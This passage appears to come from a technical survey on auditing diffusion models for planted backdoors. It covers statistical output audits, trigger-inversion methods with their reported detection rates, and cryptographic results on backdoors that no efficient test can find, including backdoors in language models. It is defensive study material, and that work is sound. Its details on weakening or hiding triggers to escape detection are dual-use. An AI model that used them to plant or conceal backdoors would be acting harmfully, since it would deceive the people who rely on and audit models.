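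A better test for varied targets is whether a particular mismatch between prompt and image persists when the prompt changes. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to list the objects in an image, compare the list with the prompt and flag any unexpected or missing object as suspicious. They warn that treating every mismatch as a backdoor would cause far too many false alarms. They therefore remove some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generate new images and check whether the mismatch remains.

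Suppose the prompt is "a dog under an umbrella" but the image shows a cat under an umbrella. The program removes the umbrella from the prompt and checks whether the model still draws a cat. An accidental cat should disappear across several such variations, so a backdoor becomes more likely if the cat keeps appearing.

A stable mismatch can still be an ordinary bias, like the wet streets PixArt draws for prompts about loneliness. To check, the auditor can delete words and invisible characters from the prompt one at a time. If an unrequested cat disappears only when the auditor deletes an apparently irrelevant word or an invisible character, that is much stronger evidence of a planted trigger.

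### Recovering a trigger from the hits

When the trigger is a pattern in the noise, the auditor may be able to reconstruct it from the confirmed hits. Each hit's initial noise contains part of the trigger, plus random variation that differs from hit to hit. Averaging cancels much of the variation but keeps the shared part. With $k$ hits, the chance error in each averaged number is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

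With 25 hits, the error is 0.2. In the example above, the auditor would need about 190,000 images to collect that many. Accidental hits contain only part of the 4 × 4 trigger, so for the perfectly trained network, the average inside the patch is about 0.54, or 2.7 times the error. If every hit contained the full trigger, the average would be 1, or five times the error. An average of 0.54 isn't enough to identify individual numbers, because about ten of the 3,024 numbers outside the patch would reach it by chance.

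The patch as a whole is unmistakable. The average of its 48 numbers has a chance error of only

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{48}}\approx0.029$$

so an average of 0.54 is nearly 19 times the error. A 4 × 4 window fits into a 32 × 32 image in 841 positions. If there were no pattern, the chance that any of those 841 averages exceeded 0.12 would be less than 3%. Even three hits would be enough in this example, since 0.54 would still be 6.5 times the error.

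The auditor doesn't know the trigger's size or shape, so the program should try windows of several sizes. A trigger's positive and negative shifts could cancel out when averaged over a window, so the program can instead divide each averaged number by its chance error, square the results and add them up. In a 48-number window without a pattern, the total would be 48, give or take about 10. If each number had shifted by 0.54 in either direction, the total would be about 400.

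False hits weaken the pattern. If five of the 25 hits are unrelated images, the average inside the patch falls from 0.54 to 0.43, so the auditor should confirm hits before averaging their noise. For comparison, the auditor should also average the noise behind a group of similar images that the backdoor didn't produce, such as blue skies. Under DDIM, similar images tend to come from similar noise, so even this group may show a faint pattern. If the backdoor acts only at later noise levels, the initial noise may show no pattern, and the auditor would also have to save and average the noise from the later steps.

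### LITeN and *Lost in the noise*

LITeN, a defence that Aiken, Branco and Jourdan presented in the book chapter *Lost in the noise* (2026), also reconstructs triggers from suspicious inputs. According to a summary in Aiken and colleagues' work on TEMPO-Diffusion, LITeN first applies a Fourier transform, which separates the noise into patterns of different sizes, to find small local abnormalities. It collects the abnormal inputs and estimates possible triggers from how their distribution differs from that of normal inputs. To remove the backdoor, it then fine-tunes the model on clean images overlaid with the recovered trigger. The summary includes no success rates.

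LITeN selects inputs whose noise looks abnormal, while an output audit selects them by the images they produce. This matters a lot when nobody has added a trigger. In the 4 × 4 example, the patch in a typical accidental hit averages 0.54. Up to one clean noise array in twelve has an equally strong patch somewhere by chance, so you can't tell from the noise alone which arrays will activate the backdoor. *DisDet*, which also tests noise, sets its threshold so that more than 99.8% of clean arrays pass, which could still produce up to 200 false alarms in an audit of 100,000 images.

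Aiken and colleagues did not test LITeN on their own models because it is designed for abnormal inputs, which TEMPO-Diffusion doesn't need. An auditor could still use LITeN's reconstruction step, with the saved noise from confirmed hits as the suspicious inputs and the rest of the saved noise as the normal ones.

### Testing the recovered pattern

To confirm that the recovered pattern acts as a trigger, the auditor adds it to fresh noise and measures how often the target appears. The pattern should include only the patch, because the averages outside the patch are mostly chance error. For the perfectly trained network, adding the patch at its average strength of 0.54 would make the target appear nearly 50% of the time, up from 0.013%. The auditor can also try stronger versions, since the real trigger may be about twice as strong as the recovered one.

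Aiken and colleagues ran a similar check on patterns they had recovered by trigger inversion. They used 512 generated images for each pattern and counted a recovery as successful if the target appeared more often than with clean noise. That standard is too lenient, because a useless pattern would meet it about half the time. On CIFAR-10, the clean rate was 13.3%, and the chance error for 512 images is about 1.5 percentage points, so an increase of one point could easily be chance. When the target rarely appears with clean noise, 512 images give much clearer evidence. At a clean rate of 0.013%, three or more targets would appear by chance in only about one test in 20,000.

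In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) also add a recovered trigger to fresh noise, but they compare how similar the outputs are with and without it. This works for a fixed target, even if the auditor has no detector for it. Counting the outputs that contain the target works better when the target is a small patch on otherwise varied images.

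The auditor should repeat the test with the pattern's values shuffled, because any strong patch in the noise could change the picture. If only the original arrangement raises the firing rate, the effect must depend on the pattern's shape. Under DDIM, a pattern recovered from a memorised image could also make that image more common, but it would probably look like a faint version of the image. A small patch with no visible connection to the picture it produces is much harder to explain without a backdoor.

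## Looking for the trigger instead of waiting for it to fire

An auditor who has the model's weights can search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear by chance. In trigger inversion, a program computes a likely trigger from the weights, and the auditor then looks at what the model generates when the noise contains it. The compute this search needs doesn't depend on how often the backdoor fires. A backdoor with a very strong trigger may fire only once in several million ordinary images, so almost any output audit would miss it. Inversion might still find it within minutes, because a trigger that strong changes how the network handles noise.

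### How Elijah reconstructs a trigger

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) presented the first method of this kind for diffusion models. A network with a planted noise trigger has to remove the trigger along with the noise, so its noise estimate contains a faint copy of the trigger, which the method exploits.

The copy is easiest to isolate at the first denoising step. The array is then practically all noise, and a clean network's best estimate of the noise is the array itself. If someone adds a pattern $\tau$ to the array, the estimate shifts by the whole of $\tau$. A network with a BadDiffusion backdoor has learned to remove its trigger $g$ gradually, so its estimate shifts by only $\lambda_T g$. Truong and Le derive the multiple for each step:

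$$\lambda_t=\frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t},\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

With DDPM's usual settings, $\alpha_T$ is 0.98 and $\bar\alpha_T$ is almost 0, which gives $\lambda_T\approx0.5$. An and colleagues had reached the same value by trial, testing multiples from 0 to 1 and keeping the one that detected backdoors best. Elijah therefore looks for the pattern that minimises

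$$\Big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big]-0.5\,\tau\,\Big\rVert$$

For a CIFAR-10 model with the DDPM sampler, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fill $\tau$ with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Add it to 100 fresh noise arrays, run the network once on each and average the outputs, so that most of the noise cancels.
3. Compare the average with half of $\tau$, and adjust every number in $\tau$ slightly in the direction that reduces the difference.
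4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 another 99 times.
5. Add the final pattern to fresh noise and generate 16 images.

The search takes little compute because it generates no images until the last step. It runs the network 10,000 times, and calculating the adjustments roughly triples the work. One DDPM image takes 1,000 runs, so the search uses about as much compute as generating 30 images, plus the 16 for the test. An output audit for a firing rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 images.

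A pattern of zeros also minimises the formula, with or without a backdoor, so the search can end at zero or at some meaningless pattern. An and colleagues therefore use two numbers calculated from the 16 images to decide whether the model has a backdoor. The first is the average distance between pairs of images, which is small if they all show the same target. The second measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, which is usually little in a target picture but more in the noisy images a clean model tends to produce when given a strange pattern.

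An and colleagues tested 151 clean models and 296 with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion backdoors. They trained a classifier on Elijah's two scores, using clean models and models with backdoors from other attacks, and it was right at least 98% of the time in every group. Either score alone caught at least 92% of the backdoored models in every group when they used only clean models to set its threshold, at a level that rejected 5% of them. Elijah also succeeded at every poison rate they tried, from 5% to 90%.

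The recovered pattern usually differed from the real trigger but still activated the backdoor, so a repair based on it can appear to work while the backdoor remains. An and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model until it treated noise with the recovered pattern like clean noise. After 20 updates the real trigger no longer worked, but a second inversion found another pattern that still produced the target. They solved this by adding the ordinary training objective to the repair. An auditor should run the inversion again after repairing a model.

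### What TERD, Diff-Cleanse and PureDiffusion changed

A multiple of 0.5 suits BadDiffusion but not every attack. TrojDiff trains its network to estimate only the noise and leaves the removal of the trigger to the attacker's modified sampler, so the correct multiple is 0. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, avoided having to choose a multiple by comparing two arrays, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that contain different noise but the same candidate pattern. They minimise

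$$\Big\lVert\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_1,t)-\epsilon_1\big)-\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_2,t)-\epsilon_2\big)\Big\rVert-w\lVert\tau\rVert$$

With the real trigger, both brackets contain the same multiple of it, so the subtraction cancels that multiple whatever its size. The last term, with a small weight $w$, keeps the search away from a pattern of zeros.

TERD first runs 3,000 rounds near full noise, where the unknown target picture has little effect. It then runs 1,000 more, using a fewsteps of DDIM to guess the target from the current pattern. It bases its verdict on the pattern, not the images. For each number $\tau_i$ in the pattern, it calculates how far noise with that shift would depart from clean noise, which is $\tau_i^2/2$ if the spread is unchanged. A trigger that covers the whole picture raises the average of these values, and a small patch raises their variance. Because the verdict doesn't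 depend on the images being alike, a backdoor with several targets can't avoid detection just by producing varied images.

On CIFAR-10, TERD classified all 100 clean and 120 backdoored models correctly. It took 11 to 24 minutes per model on an A100, a data-centre chip, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train the models.

Mo and colleagues also tested TERD against attackers who weaken the trigger to avoid detection. When they reduced a TrojDiff trigger to a tenth of its strength, TERD became less reliable. But the model's ordinary images also became noticeably poor, because clean and triggered noise overlapped too much for the network to distinguish them. Output audits and inversion therefore complement each other. Audits can help catch weak triggers, which are hard to reconstruct but tend to disturb ordinary images, while inversion can help catch strong triggers, which rarely fire by chance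 but are easier to reconstruct.

Diff-Cleanse, a defence by Jiang and colleagues, searches for a pattern that makes the generated images alike. In each round, it generates a batch of images, converts them into CLIP embeddings and adjusts the pattern to increase their average similarity. It also penalises plain or noisy images; without this penalty, accuracy fell from at least 97% to between 51% and 75%. A search can generate 10,000 images (100 per round for up to 100 rounds), as many as a large output audit, but it stops as soon as half of a batch is alike. The search took 2 to 8 minutes on a V100, an older data-centre chip.

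Diff-Cleanse can also find targets that an output audit would almost certainly miss. It correctly classified all the TrojDiff models whose target was a class in the training data, such as horses. The patterns it recovered produced the target class about 71% of the time. However, Jiang and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 for class targets. An auditor doesn't know the type of target, so they would have to try both thresholds and risk more false alarms.

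PureDiffusion (Truong and Le, 2025) extends Elijah's comparison from the first denoising step to the first 50, using the appropriate multiple $\lambda_t$ at each step. It then refines the pattern by comparing two noise arrays, much as TERD does. The formula for $\lambda_t$ depends on the attack, which the auditor doesn't know. Truong and Le suggest planting a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model and measuring the multiples there, since they hardly vary from one trigger to another. This works, but the auditor then also has to run backdoor training. The inversion itself takes about 40 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

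PureDiffusion tests both the images and the pattern, and rejects the model if either looks suspicious. When a backdoor had three targets, the image test caught 52% of the models, while the pattern test caught 97%. When the trigger resembled Gaussian noise, the image test caught 97% and the pattern test caught 24%. Together they caught at least 97% in both cases.

Truong and Le compared the three methods on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. They used the attack papers' own triggers, such as a grey box, and harder ones, such as warning signs and a large stop sign. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

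| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Standard | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 25% | 12% | 93% |
| TrojDiff | Standard | 43% | 93% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 16% | 65% | 98% |
| VillanDiffusion | Standard | 12% | 89% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 8% | 6% | 76% |

Elijah's results are far below what An and colleagues reported. Mo and colleagues had already found the same problem. With thresholds based on clean models, Elijah caught 22% of their BadDiffusion models, 48% of the TrojDiff ones and 58% of the VillanDiffusion ones, and it wrongly rejected between a third and a half of the clean models. TERD had a perfect score in its own paper but scored 6% on one group in the next paper. Each new method did best when its own authors tested it, against triggers and settings they had chosen, so PureDiffusion's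 figures may well fall too when others test it. Newer triggers have since defeated inversion methods.

### Elijah against TEMPO-Diffusion

Aiken and colleagues tested Elijah on their TEMPO-Diffusion models, which are a hard case because the trigger appears during training only at intermediate noise levels, while Elijah examines only the first step. An and colleagues had considered an attacker who introduces the trigger one step late, but their version of that attack failed.

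Aiken and colleagues adapted Elijah to models with class labels and to in-painting, and allowed up to 5,000 updates per search instead of 100. Each dataset had three backdoored models, one for each arrangement. They ran five searches on each model with each of four multiples, or 15 attempts per dataset and multiple. An attempt succeeded if the share of 512 DDIM images containing the magenta square was higher than the dataset's average with clean noise.

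| Dataset | Average rate with clean noise | Multiple | Successful attempts | Average increase when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 0.25 | 0 of 15 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 0.50 (original) | 0 of 15 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 0.75 | 1 of 15 | 6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 1.00 | 6 of 15 | 33 points |
| GTSRB | 13.5% | 0.25 | 15 of 15 | 21 points |
| GTSRB | 13.5% | 0.50 (original) | 15 of 15 | 21 points |
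| GTSRB | 13.5% | 0.75 | 15 of 15 | 16 points |
| GTSRB | 13.5% | 1.00 | 13 of 15 | 60 points |
| CALISA | 10.7% | 0.25 | 11 of 15 | 12 points |
| CALISA | 10.7% | 0.50 (original) | 12 of 15 | 13 points |
| CALISA | 10.7% | 0.75 | 13 of 15 | 22 points |
| CALISA | 10.7% | 1.00 | 12 of 15 | 39 points |

The counts of successful attempts aren't comparable between models, because success is judged against a clean-noise rate averaged over each dataset's three models. The GTSRB one-to-one model already produced the square in 21.9% of images with clean noise, so even a useless pattern would usually count as a success there. The CALISA one-to-one model's clean-noise rate was only 3.9%, so a pattern that doubled it would count as a failure. The size of the increase is more informative. On GTSRB with a multiple of 1, a successful pattern raised the rate to about 73% on average, which an auditor would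 be unlikely to miss. With smaller multiples, the rate was usually about a third.

The counts also depend on a program written to detect a magenta square. Elijah's own test would probably not have helped, because the pictures around the square still vary. Aiken and colleagues left out Diff-Cleanse for a similar reason, since it relies on outputs being more alike than usual.

Aiken and colleagues consider the number of images required a more serious problem than the success rate. The auditor doesn't know the victim class and has to repeat the search for every class. For the 40 CALISA classes, five searches per class with one multiple would require 102,400 images, or 2,560 per class. The same number of ordinary images would reveal any backdoor that fires on more than about 0.12% of the images in its class. Even the weakest CALISA model fired on 2.7%, so generating 110 ordinary images per class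 is the better method here, provided that the auditor recognises the square.

### Signals inside the model

Elijah, TERD, Diff-Cleanse and PureDiffusion all search for patterns in the noise, so they wouldn't find a trigger that works through the prompt. Several newer methods for text-to-image models monitor the network while it processes a prompt. They include the noise-estimate check in *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), the cross-attention test in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), and NaviT2I (ICCV 2025), which measures how individual words change the activity of the network's neurons.

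These three methods check one input at a time, and they can detect a backdoor only if that input contains the trigger. The noise test in *DisDet* has the same limitation. An auditor who has only the weights must therefore find the trigger first.

An auditor can avoid this problem by scanning all 49,408 CLIP tokens, since any single-token trigger would then appear in one of the prompts. A test of the model's internals could then replace a search through the finished images, which would help most when the target is a plausible object that nobody would recognise as wrong. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 490 harmless tokens, few enough to check by generating more images.

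### Steering the search towards rare outputs

Inversion shows what a backdoor does when someone supplies the trigger, but not how often it fires in ordinary use. Someone who has already generated a training set with the model would want to know that rate. Statisticians have ways to estimate how often rare events happen without waiting for them, but no published study appears to have applied these methods to backdoors in diffusion models. The figures below are calculated for a perfectly trained network with random sampling, a trigger of length 8 and a 10% poison rate. Under these assumptions, the backdoor fires about once in 63,000 images.

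The simplest method is to screen noise before generating images from it, since drawing noise takes almost no computation compared with turning it into an image. Mo and colleagues devised a test of whether an array is more likely to be clean noise or noise with the recovered trigger. They meant it for screening inputs, but an auditor could apply it to a million clean arrays and generate images only from those that look triggered. About 32 arrays would look triggered, and about 12 of those would produce the target. Generating all million images would produce the target only about 16 times, so the auditor would find most of these cases by generating just 32 images. Those 12 images would also prove that the backdoor can affect people who never alter the noise.

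Importance sampling gives an estimate of the rate itself. The auditor adds half of the recovered trigger to every noise array, which makes hits common, and then reduces the weight of each hit to correct for this. If $h_i$ is 1 when image $i$ shows the target and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{g\cdot x_i}{2}+\frac{s^2}{8}\right),\qquad x_i\sim N(g/2,\,I)$$

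The exponential is the probability of drawing $x_i$ from clean noise divided by the probability of drawing it from the shifted noise. In the example, about 39% of the images would show the target, and 3,000 images would be enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 6 million images for the same precision.

The estimate can easily be too low. If the network also fires on noise arrays that don't resemble the recovered pattern, each one has a very large weight in the shifted sample, but they are so rare there that most runs would miss them. An auditor should therefore compare the estimate with an ordinary sample. If the estimate is one in 63,000 but 3,000 ordinary images contain two hits, the backdoor has another way to fire.

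Both methods need a recovered trigger. Without one, an auditor could try splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The auditor generates 1,000 images, keeps the 10% that score highest for some suspicious feature, makes ten slightly altered copies of the noise that produced each one, and repeats the process with those copies. Five rounds can reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000 using about 5,000 images. This only works if the score rises gradually as the noise gets closer to the trigger. It might do so for a feature that can be more or less pronounced, such as a style, but not for a fixed target. For example, if the trigger makes a face model produce a cat, noise close to the trigger may still produce an ordinary face.

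## Backdoors that no feasible amount of sampling will find

An output audit can fail even if the auditor analyses every image perfectly. If a backdoor almost never fires without its trigger, nearly every image from the backdoored model could also have come from a clean one. The firing rate therefore limits how well any test of the images can work, and a short proof gives the exact limit. An auditor who reads the weights can avoid this limit, but cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of network, no efficient test of the weights works either.

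### The limit on every test of the images

A clean model and a backdoored one, run with the same noise and prompts, generate different images with some probability $p$. After $n$ independent runs, all the pairs match with probability $(1-p)^n$.

A test receives the images from only one of the two models and decides whether to flag it. If all the pairs match, the test receives the same images either way and has to reach the same verdict. The verdicts can differ only if at least one pair differs, so

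$$\Pr[\text{flags the backdoored model}]-\Pr[\text{flags the clean model}]\le 1-(1-p)^n\le np$$

The left side is the test's advantage, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for random guessing. The last step holds because the chance that at least one of $n$ events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

This limit applies even to a test that has unlimited computing power and is given an exact description of the target. If a clean model never produces the target, a test can reach the limit by flagging any model that does, so the limit equals the chance of at least one hit. For a target that clean models also draw, such as horses, even the best test falls well short of the limit.

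With a trigger of length 10, a perfectly trained network fires once in 7 million images. An audit of 300,000 images therefore has an advantage of at most about 4%, however good the detector is.

### A trigger as strong as a 128-bit key

Cryptographers consider a random 128-bit key safe from guessing. A backdoor that fires on clean inputs as rarely as someone guesses such a key has a firing rate of

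$$p=2^{-128}\approx 2.9\times10^{-39}$$

With 300,000 images, the advantage is at most about 10⁻³³. If a computer had generated a billion images per second since the Big Bang, the advantage would still be only about one in a trillion. A 50% chance of a hit would take about 2.4 × 10³⁸ images.

An ordinary noise trigger could in principle fire too rarely for sampling to find. If the trigger in the earlier 32 × 32 example shifted about 680 noise values instead of 300, its firing rate would fall to about 2⁻¹²⁸. Trigger inversion might still recover the trigger from the model's weights.

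### Choosing inputs without knowing the trigger

An auditor can also choose noise arrays or prompts deliberately instead of drawing them at random. The firing rate $p$ then no longer applies, because it describes random inputs, and the chance of finding the backdoor depends instead on how unpredictable the trigger is.

Suppose the attacker picks the trigger at random from a large set, and any single input activates the backdoor for at most a fraction $q$ of the triggers in that set. Until the first hit, the backdoored model gives the same outputs as a clean one, so the auditor learns only which inputs have failed and can't use the results to get closer to the trigger. By the same argument as before, the auditor's advantage after $n$ inputs is at most $nq$.

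For a 128-bit key, with each input testing one key, $q$ is again 2⁻¹²⁸. Trying the keys in order has a negligible advantage over random guessing for any feasible number of tries. It avoids repeats, so the auditor would be certain to succeed after 2¹²⁸ tries, compared with a 63% chance for random guessing.

This limit is much weaker if the attacker chooses a predictable trigger, such as "teddy bear". Even a random trigger needs nine CLIP tokens to exceed 128 bits, because each token adds only 15.6 bits. A pair gives 31 bits and a sequence of five gives 78. The limit also assumes that only the complete, exact trigger activates the backdoor. If the images change gradually as the input approaches the trigger, or if part of a phrase is enough to activate the backdoor, the auditor can find it much sooner.

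### Black-box and white-box undetectability

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) precisely defined undetectability for auditors with different kinds of access in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by slightly changing the application.

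A backdoor is undetectable, in the cryptographic sense, if no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage in telling backdoored models from honestly trained ones. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in that parameter. The definition describes what happens as keys get longer, so it doesn't give the risk for a particular model.

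The test for black-box undetectability can choose inputs and observe outputs, as in an output audit. The test for white-box undetectability also receives the architecture and all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues define a weaker form too, in which the test receives only averages such as the expected loss. Someone who checks a diffusion model only by its FID has similarly limited information.

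Their black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

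An auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Reading the weights doesn't make forgery feasible, but it may expose the signature check, so the theorem guarantees only black-box undetectability. It applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

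Trigger inversion would probably fail on such a model. Elijah and the methods that followed it improve a candidate pattern step by step, but a nearly correct signature has no more effect than a random one. Examples of triggered inputs wouldn't help much either, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

They could prove white-box undetectability only for much simpler networks, with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker draws those weights from a slightly different distribution, then trains the network as usual. For one of the two types of network, detecting the change is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For the other, it is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether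 random data vary slightly more in one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. These backdoors are replicable, meaning that anyone who sees one triggered input can reuse its trigger.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method. The theorem holds only if honest developers obfuscate their networks before release, for example to protect trade secrets. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes a program's workings hard to understand without changing its behaviour. If two programs of equal size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

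The proof compares three networks. The first is the original. The second has an added lock that no key opens, so it gives the same outputs as the original, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The third has a lock that the attacker's key opens. The locks differ only in a stored number, which is random in the second network and computed from the key by a pseudorandom generator in the third. No efficient test can tell the generator's output from a random number, so the third network is indistinguishable from the second, and therefore from the original.

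With 128-bit keys, the stored number has 256 bits. A random 256-bit number matches some key with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so the second lock almost certainly has no key.

For classifiers with numerical inputs, the attacker can hide the key in the inputs' least significant digits. Text has no such digits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume the attacker can hide a short code in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning, for instance through a pattern of typos. They give no practical method for doing this, and they leave non-replicability for language models to future work. They describe all their constructions as purely theoretical.

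The requirement that honest developers obfuscate their models matters because, if they release ordinary weights instead, an obfuscated model is suspicious whether or not it has a backdoor.

### Results from 2026

Three papers from 2026 study undetectable backdoors in more conventional networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, ICML 2026) gives a guarantee of undetectability that holds even against tests with unlimited computing power. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues) adapt the sparse PCA idea to standard image classifiers.

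| Paper | Type of model | Proved | Conjectured or open | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed, random first layer that compresses the input | No test of the weights has an advantage above roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, where the first layer turns $n$ numbers into $m$ | Whether much stronger backdoors also escape all efficient tests | One Fashion-MNIST network, and attempts to find the backdoor in small random matrices |
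| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained classifiers that end in fully connected layers | If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can reliably tell the backdoored model from a clean one with noise added to its weights | The hardness of sparse PCA | Three architectures on three datasets, against three detectors |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet18 and Vision Transformer classifiers | No guarantee for these networks | That no practical test works for a buyer without a clean model to compare | Four datasets, against pruning, fine-tuning, added noise and trigger inversion |

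The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues study is a secret pattern that the attacker can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. The attacker can use it to make two different pictures that the network treats as nearly identical, but not to choose an output. Without the pattern, finding such a pair is infeasible if the lattice problems are hard. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that one of Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors isn't exclusive in this way, because people without the key can produce even stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides.

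Bogdanov and colleagues' guarantee is weak at the size they tested. The first layer of their Fashion-MNIST network reduced 784 pixel values to 256. They describe a simple test that adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, a sum that is slightly smaller on average in a backdoored network. A rough calculation for this layer suggests that the test would flag 58% of backdoored networks and 42% of honest ones. Compressing the input 100 times more would shrink that gap only about tenfold. In small matrices, they planted backdoors about a billion times stronger than anything their search algorithms could find, but the guarantee doesn't cover backdoors that strong.

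Nobody knows the distribution of weights that honest training produces, so Choudhary and colleagues instead compare backdoored models with a clean classifier that has random noise added to some of its weights. They argue that the noise hardly changes the predictions, so any sound detector must accept the noisy model as clean. In their tests, the noisy and original models agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images. Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. An auditor who learned to recognise the noise could reject both the noisy clean models and the backdoored ones, and would wrongly reject few honest models if honest developers rarely add such noise.

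The theorem also concerns the limit of very wide layers, and some of the tested models are far from that limit. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 models with only noise averaged 86.8% accuracy and the backdoored ones averaged 78.3%, so accuracy alone would distinguish most of them. The Vision Transformer backdoor lowered accuracy much less, from 97.5% to 97.3%. Across all nine combinations of architecture and dataset, the three detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. Fine-tuning on clean images weakened some backdoors but left others almost intact.

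Eggen and colleagues backdoor a classifier by strengthening a direction it already uses to separate two classes, so that a trigger can push an image from one class to the other. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations of model, dataset and class pair. In some of them, however, the backdoor added little to the trigger's success rate. The trigger that made a Vision Transformer mistake cars for trucks worked 95% of the time on the backdoored model and 91% on the clean one, but in a blood-cell dataset the backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89%.

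### Which results apply to diffusion models

The limit of $np$ applies directly to diffusion models, since its proof uses only the outputs. The random inputs are the initial noise, the prompt and any noise the sampler adds later. But two diffusion models with different weights rarely produce exactly the same image, even from the same noise. If the distribution of the backdoored model's ordinary images also differs from the clean model's by a total variation distance of $\delta$ (the largest advantage any test can get from one image), $p$ in the formula becomes at most $p+\delta$. A test could then, in principle, do better than $np$, though an auditor without a clean copy may have no way to use the difference.

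The cryptographic theorems don't automatically apply to diffusion models, because they concern classifiers, other feedforward networks and language models. The signature argument looks the easiest to extend, since the classifier in it is a program that behaves normally unless it recognises a signature. A generator can check its noise or prompt for a signature in the same way. A full proof would still have to define undetectability for randomly generated images and show that the standard denoising procedure can carry out the check. Someone who reads the weights might also notice the check.

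A proof based on obfuscation would have to control rounding errors over many denoising rounds, because the conversion between networks and logical circuits is only approximate. The result would also apply only if honest developers released obfuscated diffusion models.

Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem conflicts with how a denoiser must work. At full noise, a denoiser has to return almost the whole input array as its estimate, which it can't do if its first layer reduces 3,072 numbers to a few hundred, as in the theorem. Connections that bypass the layer would solve this, but the theorem doesn't allow them. The theorem's backdoor would also need a different purpose, because having two inputs that produce the same output doesn't let an attacker choose the image.

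Choudhary and colleagues' proof relies on a classifier's answer staying the same when its internal scores move slightly. A diffusion model has no such tolerance, because noise in the weights changes the pixel values of its images, and later denoising rounds may enlarge the changes. A proof for diffusion models would need another way to decide when two models count as equally clean.

These theorems neither rule out nor provide a reliable white-box test for diffusion models, and none of this shows that backdoors in these models are always detectable. Eggen and colleagues expect that a formal proof even for their classifiers would require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which remains an open problem.

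## Deciding whether to trust downloaded weights after a clean audit

A clean audit gives an upper bound on how often a backdoor fires on inputs like the auditor's. Whether that bound is low enough depends on how an attacker would use the backdoor. An attacker may be able to supply the trigger, wait for the backdoor to fire by chance in a large service, or corrupt a dataset that someone else builds from the model's images.

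### An attacker who can supply the trigger

Some attackers can put the trigger into the input, for example as customers of a website that runs the model or by posting prompts for other people to copy. They don't need the backdoor to fire by chance, so its firing rate $p$ can be zero on the auditor's inputs, and even a very large clean audit is no evidence against it. Trigger inversion may help, although cryptographers have proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in some kinds of network so that no efficient test of the weights will find it.

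The user can also control the inputs. A service can draw the initial noise itself instead of accepting noise from customers. It can also reject prompts with unexpected characters. This would stop the Cyrillic "o" trigger in Struppek and colleagues' attack, but not a trigger that is an ordinary phrase, such as "teddy bear".

Seeds are also a risk, because people often share them with prompts. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds, so a backdoor that fires once in 7 million images would fire for about 600 of them. An attacker could find one of these seeds on their own copy of the model and publish it. Users avoid this risk if their own software picks a random seed.

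### An attacker who relies on chance

Suppose a backdoor fires on 0.001% of images. An audit of 10,000 images has only a 9.5% chance of producing the target even once, but a service that makes a million images a day will produce it in about ten of them.

By the rule of three, a clean audit of $n$ images limits $p$ to about $3/n$, so a service that makes $V$ images a day could still produce up to $3V/n$ targets a day. The table assumes a million images a day and the earlier price of $0.009 per image.

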